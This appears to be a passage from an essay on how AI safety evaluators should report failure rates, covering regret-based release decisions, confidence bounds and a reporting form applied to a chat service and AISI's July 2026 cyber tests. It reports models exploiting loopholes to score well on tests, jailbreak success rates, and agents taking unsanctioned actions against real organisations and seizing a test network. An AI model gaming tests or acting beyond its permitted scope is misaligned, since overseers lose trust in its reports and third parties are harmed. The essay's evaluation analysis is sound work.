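Sending 62% of conversations to the new model limits the largest possible regret to about 0.37 units per conversation, compared with 0.6 for a full release. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), minimax regret always mixes two options when the decision maker can mix them and can't tell which is better. The formula assumes that what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else. That may be true of bad medical advice, but an agent that attacks other companies can do great damage even if only a few customers have access to it.

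Better data can make the choice of rule irrelevant. If the service ran the earlier audit of 20,000 random conversations and found 8 harmful ones, the 95% limits would be 2,000 and 7,200 harmful conversations a month. With those limits, the loss from release would be between 0.2 and 0.72 units, and all three rules would favor release. The smaller audit of 5,000 conversations, with 2 harmful ones, put the month's total between 750 and 12,600, including the 40 already known. With that range, the loss from release would be between 0.075 and 1.26 units, so maximin would still favor delay and minimax regret would still favor release. The larger audit takes about 1,000 hours of reading, which may well be worth it to avoid a wrong decision about 10 million conversations a month.

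### What evaluators should publish

Most evaluators publish a single rate and add caveats. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated its usage policy, with a margin of 0.29 percentage points. The safety company Gray Swan does the same in a public tracker launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

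The best argument for single rates is that buyers have to compare models, and some gaps are too large for selection to explain. The odds of failure for Gemini 3.8 Flash are about 210 times those for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the ranking would reverse only if the tests exaggerated Gemini's odds more than 210 times as much as Astra's. But for Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra, a factor above 5.3 would reverse the ranking. In the hypothetical comparison of models A and B, the suite exaggerated one model's odds 11 times as much as the other's. A margin of error like Anthropic's normally covers only chance error, so it doesn't account for such differences.

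A single rate can also hide its unit, such as the number of attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anyone could quote one of these as "the" attack success rate, and readers couldn't calculate the others from it.

Those who prefer a sensitivity range argue that it is the only format that gives decision makers the information they need, which is about the system in use rather than in the test. It also shows which assumption matters. Critics object that evaluators can choose assumptions to get the range they want. Manski calls this practice "conflating science and advocacy" and lists it among the ways researchers claim more certainty than they have.

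Publishing only worst-case bounds removes that temptation, and Manski argues that scientists should admit what they don't know if they want people to trust what they do know. But he treats these bounds as a starting point for adding credible assumptions. An evaluator who reports only the worst-case bounds leaves out knowledge that could narrow them, such as how a filter chose the conversations.

A fourth view is that red teaming should produce examples, not rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that much of it works as an "existence proof" and doesn't try to quantify anything. One reproducible failure is enough to justify a repair, without any assumption about sampling. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reasoned similarly after two OpenAI models took control of AISI's Zero Energy network. According to Help Net Security, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned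 that the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but the centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Examples are less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because testers can find some failure in almost any large model. They also don't show how to interpret a test that finds no failures. Such a test is evidence about the kind of prompts it contained, though it "does not establish reliability across settings", as OpenAI warned in a 9 September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For a suite of 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if an unsafe model would fail on more than about 1 in 750 prompts, and weaker evidence below that rate.

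Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the counts and describing how the cases were selected. Readers can then calculate a single rate or the worst-case bounds themselves, and can substitute their own range for λ. They can't do this if a report gives only a percentage or a finished range.

### A short reporting form

The form below has ten entries. The middle column shows them for the chat service, and the last column for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the cyber tests AISI ran in July 2026.

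| Entry | Chat service | Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and event | A conversation with at least one response that breaks the safety policy | A run with at least one unsanctioned action against a real person or organisation |
| Population | All 10 million conversations in the month | All agent runs in normal use |
| Count | 40 | 9 |
| Exposure | 50,000 reviewed, out of 10 million | 43 test runs, none from normal use |
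| Selection process | Undocumented; probably complaints and filters | Hacking challenges with filters off and internet access; examined after a security alert |
| Judge accuracy | Assumed perfect | No false alarms assumed; missed actions would raise the count |
| 95% upper confidence limit on the sample rate | 0.104% | 34%, if the runs were independent |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.0004% to 99.5% | 0 to 100% |
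| Assumed range for λ (or for π, with incident records) | 0.5 to 20, which gives 0.004% to 0.16% | None |
| Break-even λ for a claim of "below 1 in 1,000" | 0.80 | About 264 |

The population entry is easy to neglect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gave safer answers than its predecessor to a set of difficult requests, some taken from real use and others from human red-teamers. Those requests were selected, so the result doesn't show which model is safer across all requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes its selection well. It explains that the institute turned off the filters to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes, so readers can see that the result is not a rate of successful attacks on the public.

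Kaur's template for reporting a red-team test that found nothing is longer, with 22 fields for each combination of model and type of harm. The fields cover how strongly the outcomes of similar prompts are correlated, how often the procedure succeeds against unsafe and acceptable models, and how small a difference the test could detect. An expert would want all of this, but testers who use the short form should at least allow for correlated prompts in the confidence limit. Also worth copying is Kaur's last field, which covers whether the harm is probably too rare for any feasible test to rule out and, if so, what other evidence the developer relies on.

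The template requires less information about selection. It includes the distance between the test prompts and each kind of prompt in deployment, but no worst-case bounds or range for λ. A distance between texts can be a sign that a test is unrepresentative, but readers can't use it to work out how far off the failure rate might be. Kaur also says that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. This seems optimistic, because Kaur acknowledges elsewhere that a procedure's success rate against acceptable models is hard to estimate.

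Even the simplest fields are often missing from published documents. Kaur found only one complete numerator and denominator across nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. None reported how far outcomes depended on one another. The review doesn't cover 2026 system cards, so it can't show whether reporting has since improved.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes another format, which organizes what evaluators have already published. It doesn't judge whether a score meets a safety threshold, because the criteria differ between jurisdictions and uses. A break-even value avoids part of this difficulty, since readers can calculate it for any threshold.

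### What AISI's figures support

The form prevents misreadings of the July tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and the other two occurred in a single run. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, which isn't the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, because some runs had more than one. The 122 runs cover seven models, so the table counts only Mythos 5's 43 runs.

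The rate of 9 in 43, or 21%, tells us little about anything beyond those runs. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the runs came from just two challenges, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The true upper limit for similar runs is therefore probably above 34%. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI lists five factors that may have contributed to the behaviour. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, the institute accepts that its design choices partly enabled it.

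The figures give no upper limit on the rate in normal use. If the test conditions multiplied the odds of this behaviour by more than 264, it would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal runs. The effect may have been that large, since few customers give an agent hacking tasks with its filters off, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The figures also don't measure harm. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, so counting harm instead would give 0 out of 43, with an upper limit of 6.7% for a fair sample.

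The strongest claim the published figures support is that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in at least 9 of 43 runs on two hacking challenges, with its filters off and the internet open. That lower bound was enough for AISI to decide to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of its evaluations around 1 October.
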